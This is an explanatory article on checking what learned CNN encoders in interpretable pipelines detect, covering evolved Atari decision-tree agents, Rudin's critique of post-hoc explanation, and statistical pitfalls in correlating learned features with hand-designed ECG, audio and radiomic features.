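# Learned CNN encoders inside interpretable pipelines: checking them against hand-designed features and seeing what they detect

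## How a readable system comes to contain an unreadable part

An interpretable pipeline is a decision system with two stages. The first stage, the encoder, turns a raw image, sound or signal into a handful of numbers. The second, the decision module, uses those numbers to make the decision. It is a model small enough for a person to follow, such as a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action or a class) or a short linear formula. In many such systems the encoder is a convolutional neural network, and nobody can tell from its trained weights what the numbers it produces stand for, so only the decision module is readable.

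The design addresses the difficulty of building a readable tree on raw inputs. One frame of an Atari video game has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. A tree could in principle branch on these directly, with conditions such as "the red value in row 93, column 41 exceeds 0.6". A reader could understand each condition but would learn almost nothing from it, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own and a ball that moves slightly to the left changes a different set of numbers. Sound has the same problem, since the value of sample 8,211 in a recording with 16,000 samples per second depends on when the recording started.

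A readable rule needs quantities that keep their meaning from one input to the next, such as the height of a ball, the loudness of a voice or the area of a lesion. For some of these a person can write a formula, and the result is a hand-designed feature. Where nobody knows a good formula, designers let training find the quantities instead, and these are learned features. If $x$ is the raw input, the pipeline computes

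$$z = f(x), \qquad a = g(z),$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $z$ its list of learned features, $g$ the decision module and $a$ the decision. Reading $g$ gives the exact relation between $z$ and $a$, but it gives nothing about the relation between $x$ and $z$.

### What a convolutional encoder computes

A convolutional network rests on one operation. A filter, also known as a kernel, is a small array of weights. The network places it over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products, writes down the sum, and moves the filter along by a step. For an image $X$ with colour planes $c$ and a filter $K$, the response at row $y$ and column $x$ is

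$$R[y,x] = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{c} K[i,j,c]\; X[y+i,\,x+j,\,c].$$

A one-dimensional example shows why this is useful. Applying the filter (−1, +1) to the signal 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, with the 1 at the step in the signal. If the step came one place later, the 1 would too. The same few weights therefore detect the same pattern wherever it occurs, which single-pixel conditions cannot do.

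The grid of responses from one filter is its activation map, and the output of one filter is a channel. A layer with 32 filters produces 32 channels, each with its own map. Most networks then set the negative responses to zero, because without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to one linear operation. The next layer slides its filters over the whole stack of maps, so a filter of 3 by 3 positions over 32 channels has 288 weights. A person can look at a first-layer filter as a tiny colour picture because its weights multiply colours. The weights one layer up multiply the responses of earlier filters, so those filters cannot be viewed this way and are hard to read directly.

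CNNs often have a pooling step between convolutions, which replaces each small block of an activation map, say 2 by 2 values, with the block's maximum or average. Pooling shrinks the maps and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts. It also widens the receptive field, the region of the input that can affect one value in a map. Each new layer of width $k$ widens the field by $k-1$ times the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring values of the layer below. For example, a 5 by 5 convolution has a receptive field 5 pixels wide. A 2 by 2 pooling step widens it to 6 and doubles the distance between neighbouring values to 2 pixels, so a second 5 by 5 convolution adds 4 times 2, for a total of 14. Pixels outside the receptive field cannot affect the value, and many of those inside may have little effect on it.

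Finally, the network condenses its last maps into one list of numbers, called the embedding, either by averaging each map or by passing all the values through a final layer of weighted sums. Each number in the embedding is one learned feature.

### A pipeline evolved for Atari games

Custode and Iacca (2022) introduced interpretable pipelines under that name in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, and tested them on Pong, Bowling and Boxing. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from a score, without being given the correct moves. Their encoder, the "vision module", is about as small as a convolutional encoder can be, with a single layer and no pooling. It consists of two kernels of 5 by 5 pixels by 3 colours, or 75 weights each, according to Custode's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for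 Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

For every frame the program cuts off the top 35 rows of pixels, so that the pipeline cannot use the score display, rescales the rest to 96 by 96 and brings the values into the range from 0 to 1. Each kernel then produces an activation map of 92 by 92 responses. From this map the program keeps only the position of the largest response,

$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\max_{(x,y)} R[y,x],$$

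and discards the other 8,463 values. Two kernels yield two positions, so the decision tree receives four numbers. The order of the four is fixed, which allows a condition in the tree to refer always to the same kernel. One property of this step matters later: there is always a largest response somewhere, so a kernel returns a position even when the object that it usually marks is hidden, and the tree has no means of telling the two cases apart.

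Ordinary gradient training does not work easily through a step that picks out a maximum. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), which Custode and Iacca built on, describes an agent with the same obstacle, since it ranks image patches by importance and discards all but the top ones. The paper uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws many settings of the weights at random, scores them and shifts the next draw towards the better ones. Custode and Iacca used CMA-ES for their kernels and genetic programming, which mutates and selects small programs, for the trees. Each population had 50 members. The procedure paired every vision module with every tree, except where a clustering step found near-duplicates. Each pair played three episodes, and each member received the mean score of its best pairing.

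The only signal in this procedure is the pair's game score, so nothing rewards a kernel for marking an object that a person could name. The authors assigned names afterwards, when they looked at where the kernels of the best pipelines responded.

For Pong they identified the two entities as the player's racket, with coordinates $x_r, y_r$, and the ball, with coordinates $x_b, y_b$. After they had deleted by hand the conditions that never changed their truth value, the tree was this:

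```
if 53.9 > y_r:
    if y_b < x_r:   DOWN
    else:           do nothing
else:
    if 87.4 > y_b:  UP
    else:           do nothing
```

Vertical positions are measured from the top of the image. Suppose that in one frame the racket kernel responds most strongly at (82, 40) and the ball kernel at (50, 60). Since 53.9 is greater than 40, the racket is in the upper part and the first branch applies. Its condition compares the ball's vertical position with the racket's horizontal position, $x_r$, which is always 82 because the racket moves only up and down. The condition therefore means "the ball is not near the bottom wall". Since 60 is less than 82, the action is DOWN. If a few frames later the racket is at 58 and the ball is still at 60, the other branch applies, and the action is UP because 87.4 is greater than 60.

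Anyone can follow this rule and see something the score would not reveal, which is that the tree never compares the ball's height with the racket's. It moves the racket back towards a line slightly below the middle of the image as long as the ball is clear of the bottom, and otherwise leaves the racket where it is. That would be a poor way to play against varied opponents, yet the pipeline won every point, plausibly because evolution found a routine suited to a game that repeats itself almost exactly. The condition $y_b < x_r$ also shows how much the rule depends on the encoder. If the racket kernel ever responded most strongly to something on the left of the screen, for example at $x = 14$, the threshold would drop from 82 to 14 and the racket would almost never move.

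Custode and Iacca ran the evolution five times for each game and setting, then tested the best pipeline from each run on 100 unseen episodes. In the harder setting, the emulator uses stochastic frame-skipping, so the time between observations varies. Custode explains that this makes speeds harder for the agent to estimate, and that the agent cannot predict how long an action will last.

| Game | Mean score without frame-skipping (standard deviation) | Mean score with frame-skipping (standard deviation) | Best score of opaque agents, with frame-skipping |
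|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.00 (0.00) | −6.97 (8.49) | 21 |
| Bowling | 220.20 (18.00) | 189.68 (5.06) | 260 |
| Boxing | 92.78 (3.09) | 48.59 (19.05) | 100 |

Published results for the opaque agents cover only the harder setting, so only the last two columns are directly comparable. In that comparison, the evolved pipelines perform clearly worse. In Pong, they go from a perfect record in the easier setting to losing more points than they win in the harder one.

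What they offer in return is simplicity, which Custode and Iacca measured with a formula that other researchers had fitted to the answers in a survey and that they rewrote as a complexity score:

$$\mathcal{M}' = -0.2 + 0.2\,\ell + 0.5\,n_o + 3.4\,n_{nao} + 4.5\,n_{naoc}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols in the model, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_{nao}$ the number of non-arithmetic operations, and $n_{naoc}$ the length of the longest chain of nested non-arithmetic operations. A constant scores zero. Custode scores the evolved pipelines on the order of $10^2$ and the opaque agents on the order of $10^7$. The score is a fair measure of how much there is to read but a poor measure of what it means, because a kernel adds the same amount whether its strongest response falls on the racket every time or half the time.

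### What a name in a rule commits one to

The Boxing pipeline, for example, has a decision tree with one condition and two actions. It punches if $y_p < y_o$ and otherwise moves up. Custode interprets $p$ as the player's fist and $o$ as the opponent's right arm, so the rule is to punch when above the opponent and otherwise climb. This policy is very short and easy to explain, and the best pipeline scored 98 out of a possible 100.

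Custode adds that the vision module is imperfect and that the kernel for the player sometimes picks out part of the opponent. He does not say how often. In those frames, the tree compares two points on the opponent's body, so "punch when you are above the opponent" does not describe what the program computes, even though the tree itself is unchanged. The score hardly suffers, perhaps because, as Custode notes, the opponent chases the player, so punching is the right move much of the time whatever the two numbers are.

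Anyone can confirm from the tree that the program punches when its second input is smaller than its fourth. That the second input is the player's height is an empirical claim about the encoder, and it may hold in most frames and fail in others. Calling the input $y_p$ merges the two claims. A high score is weak evidence for the second claim, especially in this design, because the trees evolved alongside the kernels. Custode expected the trees to become robust to the vision module's errors and found that they did. The coordinates were "pretty noisy", but the policies still played well. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system decides correctly although its features do not mean what their names suggest.

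Bowling shows that even the people who built a pipeline can have trouble interpreting it. The second condition of the Bowling tree is $x_p > x_b$, where $p$ is the person and $b$ is the ball. The tree chooses DOWN if the condition is true and throws the ball otherwise. Custode explains that the ball is behind the person before the throw, and that the tree throws while the ball is still in hand. But the bowler stands on the left and the pins are on the right, so a ball behind the person makes $x_p > x_b$ true, and the printed tree gives DOWN. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the tree unless the kernels mark points on the person and the ball that reverse their order. Checking this would require looking at where the kernels respond, which the tree doesn't show.

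With deeper encoders, the feature names tend to disappear altogether. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) took deep agents trained on Atari games, used a convolutional network to reduce each observation to 16 learned features, and fitted decision trees to imitate the agents' choices. In MsPacman, the trees matched the returns of two of the three agents almost exactly. The third agent only ever took one action, so imitating it proved nothing. One path through such a tree goes right because feature 13 is 6.81 (above 0.81), then left because feature 7 is 0.00 (not above 1.97), and ends in action 7 because feature 11 is 11.71 (not above 20.08).

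A person can trace that path correctly and still not know why Pac-Man moved. Qian and colleagues also computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, but a large share for feature 13 shows only that feature 13 matters. They acknowledge the "semantic opacity" of the Atari encoder and leave naming its features to future work. In their third environment, a lunar lander, the inputs are velocities, angles and leg contacts, so a person can read the fitted equations in physical terms. The decision modules come from the same families in both cases, and the difference in readability comes entirely from their inputs.

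### Rudin's objection and the reply

One response is to do without such encoders. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects to the practice of training an opaque model and then building a second model to explain it. She calls a model interpretable if its designer has constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects the known structure of the domain.

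Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", because an explanation that agreed with the original model everywhere would be that model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know which 10%. An explanation can also agree with the model for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but it would explain them by race, which the first model never used.

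Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors and is used in American courts. In her own work on failures of New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, while interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. She suggests a possible mandate against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well.

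In all these examples, the columns of the data already mean something before any learning starts. Rudin says her claim holds particularly for structured data with meaningful features. The reply to her concerns data without such columns. Custode and Iacca observe that interpretable models struggle with raw data, especially when there are many inputs and no single one is informative. A person could design the missing features by hand, but these would contain only what the designer thought of, which may be too little for a medical image or a recorded voice. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she holds that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider, unresolved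 dispute between those who expect accuracy to fall as models become easier to explain and those who consider this trade-off uncommon in practice.

The reply is plausible for images and sound, but Custode and Iacca's experiments do not establish it, because they include no pipeline with hand-designed inputs. In Pong, a few lines of code that search for the colours of the ball and the rackets might have worked as well as the evolved kernels. Rudin's first argument also still applies to a learned encoder that feeds a tree. The label "player" on a kernel's output is an explanation in her sense, an approximate account that somebody attached to the kernel after training. If the label fits 90% of the frames, the rule that contains it is misleading in the other 10%.

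### Three questions about an encoder

Anyone who accepts a learned encoder therefore has to test the labels. The question "what does this feature detect?" is too vague to test because it combines three questions: what information the encoder carries, what in the input drives it, and whether the decision depends on it. The answers can differ, as a second Pong agent shows.

The agent in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) is a concept bottleneck model, which means that it must first express the screen in named concepts and then choose an action using only those concepts. Its decisions depended on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely not on the ball. This looked absurd until the authors examined the enemy's movements. The game's code makes the enemy paddle follow the height of the ball with a small delay, which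 they say was previously unknown. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the enemy paddle may well be the more reliable guide.

The height of the enemy paddle thus carries information about the height of the ball, and the two move together over many frames. But the feature is computed from the paddle's pixels, so erasing the ball from a single frame would not change its value. A feature that correlates with one thing but is computed from another can do real damage outside games. Rudin cites the case of Zech and colleagues, whose network for X-ray images was picking up the word "portable" in the picture, which indicates the type of equipment rather than anything about the patient's anatomy.

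Whether the decision depends on a feature is yet another question. The Pong agent had the ball's position among its concepts but made little use of it, so a perfect demonstration that the encoder locates the ball would have been almost no help in understanding how the agent plays. Finding out requires changing or removing the feature and watching how the decisions change. The test used two altered versions of the game. In one, the enemy plays on but is invisible. In the other, it stops moving once it has returned the ball, so for a while its height no longer indicates the ball's height.

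## Correlating single learned features with hand-designed ones

The easiest way to find out what information a learned feature carries is to compare it with quantities people already understand. If one output of an encoder rises and falls with loudness across many recordings, a reasonable first guess is that the output represents loudness. The comparison does not require retraining the encoder or inspecting its weights. However, two quantities can also correlate by chance or because a third drives both.

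### The correlation matrix

The procedure starts with $n$ inputs that the encoder did not see in training. On its training inputs a network can produce features that fit those particular cases too closely, and the correlations may not hold for new ones. For each input $i$, the analyst runs the encoder to obtain the learned features $z_{i1},\dots,z_{ip}$ and computes the hand-designed features $h_{i1},\dots,h_{iq}$ from the same input. Pearson's correlation between learned feature $j$ and hand-designed feature $k$ is

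$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)(h_{ik}-\bar h_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)^2\,\sum_i (h_{ik}-\bar h_k)^2}},$$

where the bars denote means over the $n$ inputs. At 1 or −1 the points of the scatter plot lie exactly on a straight line, and at 0 there is no linear relation. The square, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in one feature that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

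Spearman's correlation $\rho$ is the same formula applied to ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of input $i$. Suppose five lesions have areas of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a learned feature takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0. The feature always rises with area, but not along a straight line, so Pearson gives 0.85 and Spearman gives 1. Learned features have no natural unit, which often makes Spearman the better choice. Neither coefficient finds a relation that turns back on itself. A feature that responds most strongly to medium-sized lesions can have a correlation near zero with size.

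The $p \times q$ coefficients form the correlation matrix. The analyst sorts them by absolute value and checks a scatter plot for each of the strongest pairs, because a single extreme case can produce a high Pearson coefficient.

A test of significance for a single pair uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}},$$

which follows Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom when the two features are unrelated and roughly normal. With thousands of pairs this test is far too lenient, since at the usual 5% level one unrelated pair in twenty passes. Zhang, Lobo-Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Prognostic Performance in Resectable Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, put the probability of at least one false positive above 99% when someone tests 3,540 image features one by one against patients' survival.

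The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, which is safe but strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$. Under fairly mild conditions, this keeps the expected share of false matches among the kept pairs at or below $\alpha$. A third method suits feature sets with many near-duplicates. The analyst shuffles the rows of one table so that features from different patients are paired, recomputes the whole correlation matrix and records its largest absolute value. After a thousand shuffles, the analyst keeps a pair from the unshuffled data only if its absolute correlation exceeds 95% of these maxima.

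### Signals and activation maps need alignment

A learned feature that is one number per input can go directly into the matrix. An activation map has many values, and their positions do not line up with positions in the input. A filter 8 samples wide that slides over a signal of 500 samples produces 493 responses, each computed from a stretch whose centre is 3.5 samples after its start. Many networks pad the edges with zeros to keep the original length, which changes the offset. Pooling over pairs of values then halves the number of positions.

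The analyst therefore brings both sequences to the same scale and compares them over a range of shifts. For sequences $a$ and $b$ and a shift $\tau$, the normalised cross-correlation is

$$r(\tau) = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_{t+\tau}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_{t+\tau}-\bar b)^2}},$$

with sums and means over the positions where the two overlap. Take two sequences of six values that are zero except for a single 1, at position 3 in the first and position 5 in the second. At $\tau=0$ the correlation is −0.2, and at $\tau=2$ it is 1. Only shifts that the architecture can explain should count, because every extra shift is another chance for a lucky match. In a heartbeat signal, a shift by one whole beat may fit almost as well as the right one.

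Ferretti, Barbiero and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Uncovering Feature Extraction from Temporal Signals in Deep CNN*, compared 15 hand-designed features of electrocardiograms with the activation maps of a one-dimensional network that had ten convolutional layers. They used half-hour recordings from 48 patients, with about 109,000 heartbeats in 16 classes, and cut them into segments of 500 samples. The hand-designed features included the mean, maximum, root mean square, skewness and crest factor, which is the maximum divided by the root mean square.

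They computed the correlation between each filter and each feature on every segment, then averaged it over all segments. They call the measure cross-correlation, but their formula compares the sequences only at zero shift. They don't explain how they turned a feature such as the mean, which is one number per segment, into a sequence. Repeating that number would give a sequence with no variance, for which correlation is undefined, so perhaps they computed the features in short windows.

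Thirteen of the 15 features had their strongest match in the first layer and the other two in the second. Several of them matched the same two filters with opposite signs:

| Hand-designed feature | First filter, layer 1 | Second filter, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.882 | 0.497 |
| Maximum | −0.808 | 0.685 |
| Crest factor | −0.838 | 0.725 |
| Impulse factor (maximum divided by mean absolute value) | −0.780 | 0.711 |

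Ferretti and colleagues conclude that the network learned features similar to the hand-designed ones, and that these features are fundamental to the task. They interpret the first filter as a measure of how extreme the peaks are, and the second, which correlated at 0.88 with the root mean square, as a measure of amplitude. The table gives little support for the idea that the filters measure two different things, since they look more like rough mirror images of each other.

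Correlations of this size could also arise without training. A first-layer filter in this network covers only 8 samples, or 22 milliseconds of signal. Neighbouring samples of a heartbeat are usually almost equal, so the filter's response is close to the signal multiplied by the sum of the filter's weights. The response therefore follows the signal, inverted if the sum is negative, even when the weights are random. The study did not include an untrained network as a control, which would have shown how much of the 0.88 correlation is due to training.

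Their second argument is based on accuracy. On a simpler five-class task, a small network that received only the 15 features reached 96%, and a convolutional network reached 99.6%. They attribute the difference to more abstract features in the convolutional network's later layers. But this was a new four-layer network, and they did not compute its correlations. They also split the segments randomly into training and validation sets, so heartbeats from one patient could appear in both.

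### Loudness in a music network

In *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features*, Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2019) studied three convolutional networks using amateur recordings of musical instruments. For the deep layers, they compared one activation per unit with the recording's mean loudness or onset rate (notes begun per second), so they needed no alignment. In VGGish, a network pretrained on the large AudioSet collection, one unit in a layer of 4,096 correlated with loudness at $r=0.76$.

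That is 58% shared variance, which could be enough to justify naming the unit after the feature. But this unit is the best of 4,096 candidates, and the paper does not give the number of recordings. With 20 recordings, chance alone would produce an average of 0.4 units with a correlation this strong, positive or negative. With 50, it would produce practically none. Even a real correlation would not show what the unit responds to. Trumpets are louder than flutes, for instance, so a unit that detects brass instruments could correlate with loudness without measuring it.

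For the shallow layers, Slizovskaia and colleagues had to compare whole activation maps with the harmonic and percussive parts of a spectrogram, which standard software can separate. The harmonic part contains sustained tones, which appear as horizontal lines, and the percussive part contains hits, which appear as vertical lines. Padding had shifted the maps and pooling had shrunk them, so correlating them position by position would have failed. The researchers instead used SIFT, a computer-vision method that describes the area around distinctive points in an image so that software can find the same points in another image at a different position and scale.

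Some maps in the first layer of VGGish resembled the harmonic or the percussive part, but those in the second layer had no strong correspondence to either. Results for another network were inconsistent, and the authors suspect false matches. These may have arisen partly because standard SIFT disregards rotation, which is useful for photographs, but a horizontal and a vertical line in a spectrogram mean different things.

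### Radiomic features as explanations of a breast ultrasound network

Medicine has the largest ready-made stock of hand-designed image features. Radiomics is the practice of computing hundreds of them from an outlined region such as a tumour. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, sort them into four families: statistics of the pixel intensities, shape, texture, and higher-order features, which are mostly the same kinds of quantity computed after a filter has transformed the image. One texture feature, contrast, is

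$$\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 P(i,j),$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels $i$ and $j$. It is zero for a uniform patch and grows with abrupt changes of brightness.

In *RAD4XCNN*, Prinzi, Militello and colleagues (2024) used 474 radiomic features to explain networks that distinguish benign from malignant breast lesions in ultrasound images. They wanted an alternative to saliency maps after three methods of producing them had given conflicting results. They trained the networks on a public collection, fine-tuned them on 80% of 237 lesions from a hospital in Palermo, and tested them on the other 20%. Another 115 lesions from a hospital in Cefalù served as external validation. Two of the three networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, are convolutional. The third is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other from the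 first layer. For comparison, they also trained three standard classifiers (XGBoost, a random forest and a support vector machine) on the radiomic features.

| Model | Accuracy in cross-validation, % | Palermo test, % | Cefalù, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.6 | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| Vision transformer | 93.7 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| Radiomics, XGBoost | 61.5 | 47.2 | 61.1 |
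| Radiomics, random forest | 59.9 | 58.3 | 51.1 |
| Radiomics, support vector machine | 65.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 |

The Palermo column needs some caution because the authors describe a test set of 47 lesions, but the percentages are consistent with 36. The sensitivities and specificities fit 15 malignant lesions for the networks and 13 for the radiomic classifiers, so the two groups of models were apparently not tested on the same patients. With 36 lesions, each one changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points.

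To explain the learned features, Prinzi and colleagues computed Spearman's correlation between every radiomic feature $r_i$ and every learned feature $d_j$ and applied a threshold $M$:

$$T(\rho_{ij},M) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \rho_{ij} \ge M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They tried thresholds of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 and assumed that features which pass "describe the same phenomenon". For ResNet50, Energy and TotalEnergy had the most matches, with 15 at the lowest threshold, then 9, 4 and 2. The remaining matches were all with SizeZoneNonUniformity, DependenceNonUniformity and RunLengthNonUniformity, counting the versions computed after a wavelet filter with the originals. The vision transformer had no matches. From this they conclude that convolutional and radiomic features share the principle of extracting local characteristics, and that their method gives a global explanation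 of the network.

The assumption is too strong for coefficients of this size. A correlation of 0.45 means that the ranks share about 20% of their variance, and 0.30 means 9%. Even a learned feature that correlates with Energy at 0.45 therefore has about 80% of its rank variance unaccounted for by Energy. This remainder appears to matter, because the classifiers that could choose from the radiomic features were still clearly less accurate than ResNet50.

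Hand-designed features can also outperform learned ones. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Activation Maps with Hand-crafted Radiomics Features* (Merchant, 2025) studies the progression of a childhood brain tumour in MRI scans. On one type of scan, a network with radiomic inputs was more accurate than a convolutional network (0.92 versus 0.81). The convolutional network's activation maps still correlated with tumour shape, minimum and maximum intensity, and texture. These features cover most of the radiomic families, so the correlations hardly narrow down what the maps detect.

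*RAD4XCNN* also applies its threshold to signed correlations, so a learned feature with a correlation of −0.9 would count as unmatched, although the next layer could use it just as well through a negative weight. In the heartbeat study, the same rule would have discarded the strongest match for the mean.

A match with one radiomic feature also doesn't establish what a learned feature means, because radiomic features overlap so much. For example, TotalEnergy is Energy multiplied by the physical size of a pixel, so the two rank the lesions identically if all images have the same pixel size. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* similarly argues that predictive features often do not correspond to biomarkers, because the features correlate so highly with one another.

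### How many matches luck would produce

ResNet50 normally ends in 2,048 learned features. With 474 radiomic features, that makes 970,752 pairs. If the two sets had nothing to do with each other, the t formula gives the number of pairs that would still pass the positive threshold, depending on the number of lesions:

| Lesions in the comparison | Expected pairs at 0.30 or above | Expected pairs at 0.45 or above |
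|---|---|---|
| 47 (Palermo test set as described) | about 19,700 | about 730 |
| 115 (Cefalù) | about 550 | 0.2 |
| 190 (Palermo training set) | about 13 | practically none |
| 237 (all of Palermo) | about 1 | practically none |

For 47 lesions, a cruder normal approximation would put the last figure at about 1,100 instead of 730. These figures are averages, and the actual number in one study could be far higher or lower because many features are near-copies of one another, so chance matches occur in groups. The Bonferroni correction would require an absolute correlation of about 0.70 with 47 lesions and about 0.35 with 237.

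Whether the matches at 0.45 mean anything therefore depends on the sample, and Prinzi and colleagues do not state which sample they used or how many learned features they had. With 47 lesions and 2,048 learned features, each radiomic feature should have had about 40 matches at 0.30 by chance. The highest count was 15 and most radiomic features had none, so either the sample was larger or there were far fewer learned features.

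If the sample was larger, luck is a poor explanation for the matches, but a larger sample from Palermo must include lesions used to fine-tune the network. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 93.6% in cross-validation to 72.2% on the test set, which suggests that the network fits new lesions much less well. Correlations found on the training lesions might also be weaker on new ones.

### Lesion size as a common cause

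All five matched features have something in common that their names do not reveal. Energy is the sum of the squared pixel values in the lesion, $\sum_i x_i^2$, so a lesion with twice as many pixels of the same brightness has twice the Energy. The three non-uniformity features have the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j^2,$$

where $n_j$ counts, for example, the unbroken runs of $j$ pixels with the same grey level and $N$ is the total number of runs. If a lesion grows and its texture stays the same, all the counts double together and so does the result. Each of the five features is thus partly a measure of size.

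The network could also have learned size. Before training, the authors cut out each lesion and fitted it to 128 by 128 pixels, shrinking larger cut-outs and padding smaller ones with zeros, so small lesions had a black border. The Palermo lesions ranged from 4 to 90 millimetres. The matched learned features may therefore respond mainly to the amount of black in the patch, and correlate with Energy only because small lesions have both a wide border and a low sum.

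This is a hypothesis that Prinzi and colleagues do not discuss. They interpret Energy as a measure of grey-level intensity and connect it with the dark appearance of most malignant lesions in ultrasound. The software they used also computes shape features such as area and perimeter, but none of these appears among the matches. If size alone were responsible, area should have matched about as often as Energy, provided that the comparison included it. The learned features may follow the total brightness of the patch, which depends on both size and intensity.

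Partial correlation would help to decide. It measures how two features $u$ and $v$ move together after removing what a straight-line prediction from a third variable $s$, here the lesion's area, accounts for in each:

$$r_{uv\cdot s} = \frac{r_{uv}-r_{us}\,r_{vs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{us}^2)(1-r_{vs}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a learned feature correlates with Energy at 0.45, and Energy correlates with area at 0.90. If the learned feature correlates with area at 0.50, the numerator is $0.45 - 0.50\times0.90 = 0$, so the partial correlation is zero. If it correlates with area at only 0.20, the partial correlation is 0.63, which is stronger than the original. A correlation of 0.45 can therefore be an artefact of size or understate a real relation. Using ranks instead of values gives the partial version of Spearman's coefficient. A simpler check is to use the normalised non-uniformity features, which largely remove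 the growth with size by dividing by $N^2$ instead of $N$.

Partial correlation removes only the influence of variables that someone thought to measure. If the area is measured from an inaccurate outline, some of its influence also remains.

A learned feature and a hand-designed one can correlate because both vary with the diagnosis. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*Rad-VLSM*, 2026) built a system for breast ultrasound that combines learned visual features with 63 radiomic ones. They used 559 images of cancers and of sclerosing adenosis, a benign condition. When they correlated the learned features that best separated the two diagnoses with the top-ranking radiomic features, the highest coefficient was about 0.52. One of the best matches was GrayLevelNonUniformity, which increases with lesion size, as the features in *RAD4XCNN* do.

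They conclude from the correlation of 0.52 that the network encodes clinically meaningful properties, because the correlation is significant, and that the two feature sets are complementary, because it is moderate. The first conclusion does not follow, because both sets contain features chosen for their ability to separate cancer from adenosis, and any two such features will correlate. If each correlates with the diagnosis at 0.72 and they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is $0.72 \times 0.72 = 0.52$. Computing the coefficients separately among the cancers and among the benign lesions would remove this effect.

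The same paper has better evidence that the two kinds of feature are complementary. The system correctly classified 94.1% of the validation images with both kinds, 89.8% without the radiomic features, and 86.4% with the radiomic features alone. This comparison directly measures whether one set adds something to the other, and it doesn't depend on interpreting a coefficient of 0.52.

### What a missing match means

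Low correlations can lead to the opposite mistake. In the pancreatic cancer study mentioned above, Zhang and colleagues compared 1,428 radiomic features from the CT scans of 68 patients with features learned by two networks. One network was trained on everyday photographs and supplied 2,048 features, and the other was trained on lung scans and supplied 64. Their mean absolute correlations with the radiomic features were 0.15 and 0.16, respectively. The researchers concluded that most learned features were independent of the radiomic ones and that the two sets complement each other.

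A mean of 0.15 is indeed low. For unrelated features and $n$ patients, the expected absolute correlation is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(n-1)}},$$

or 0.10 with 68 patients. But the radiomic features correlated with one another at a mean of only 0.27, although this kind of feature is notorious for redundancy. On a scale where chance gives 0.10 and a highly redundant set gives 0.27, a value of 0.15 cannot establish independence. Averaging over almost three million pairs buries the few that matter.

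Some individual pairs were strongly correlated, including one feature of the lung network and a texture measure called cluster prominence, at 0.93. Chance would not produce a correlation that high among unrelated, roughly normal features. However, cluster prominence contains a fourth power, so a few unusual tumours can dominate a Pearson coefficient. A scatter plot or Spearman correlation would help check for this. The lung network's average correlations with whole families of features ranged from 0.06 for shape to 0.36 for one group of texture features, so tumour size is unlikely to explain the correlations here.

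As with the breast ultrasound system, predictive performance is more direct evidence that the feature sets complement each other. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.57 with the radiomic features, 0.74 with the better of the two learned sets and 0.86 with everything combined. The test group had only 30 patients, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

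Noise in the hand-designed feature can also hide a match. Neha and Shukla point out that small changes to a lesion's outline can considerably alter its shape and higher-order texture features. If only 60% of the variance in such a feature is real and the rest is measurement noise, even a perfect detector of the underlying property will correlate with the measured feature at no more than $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$.

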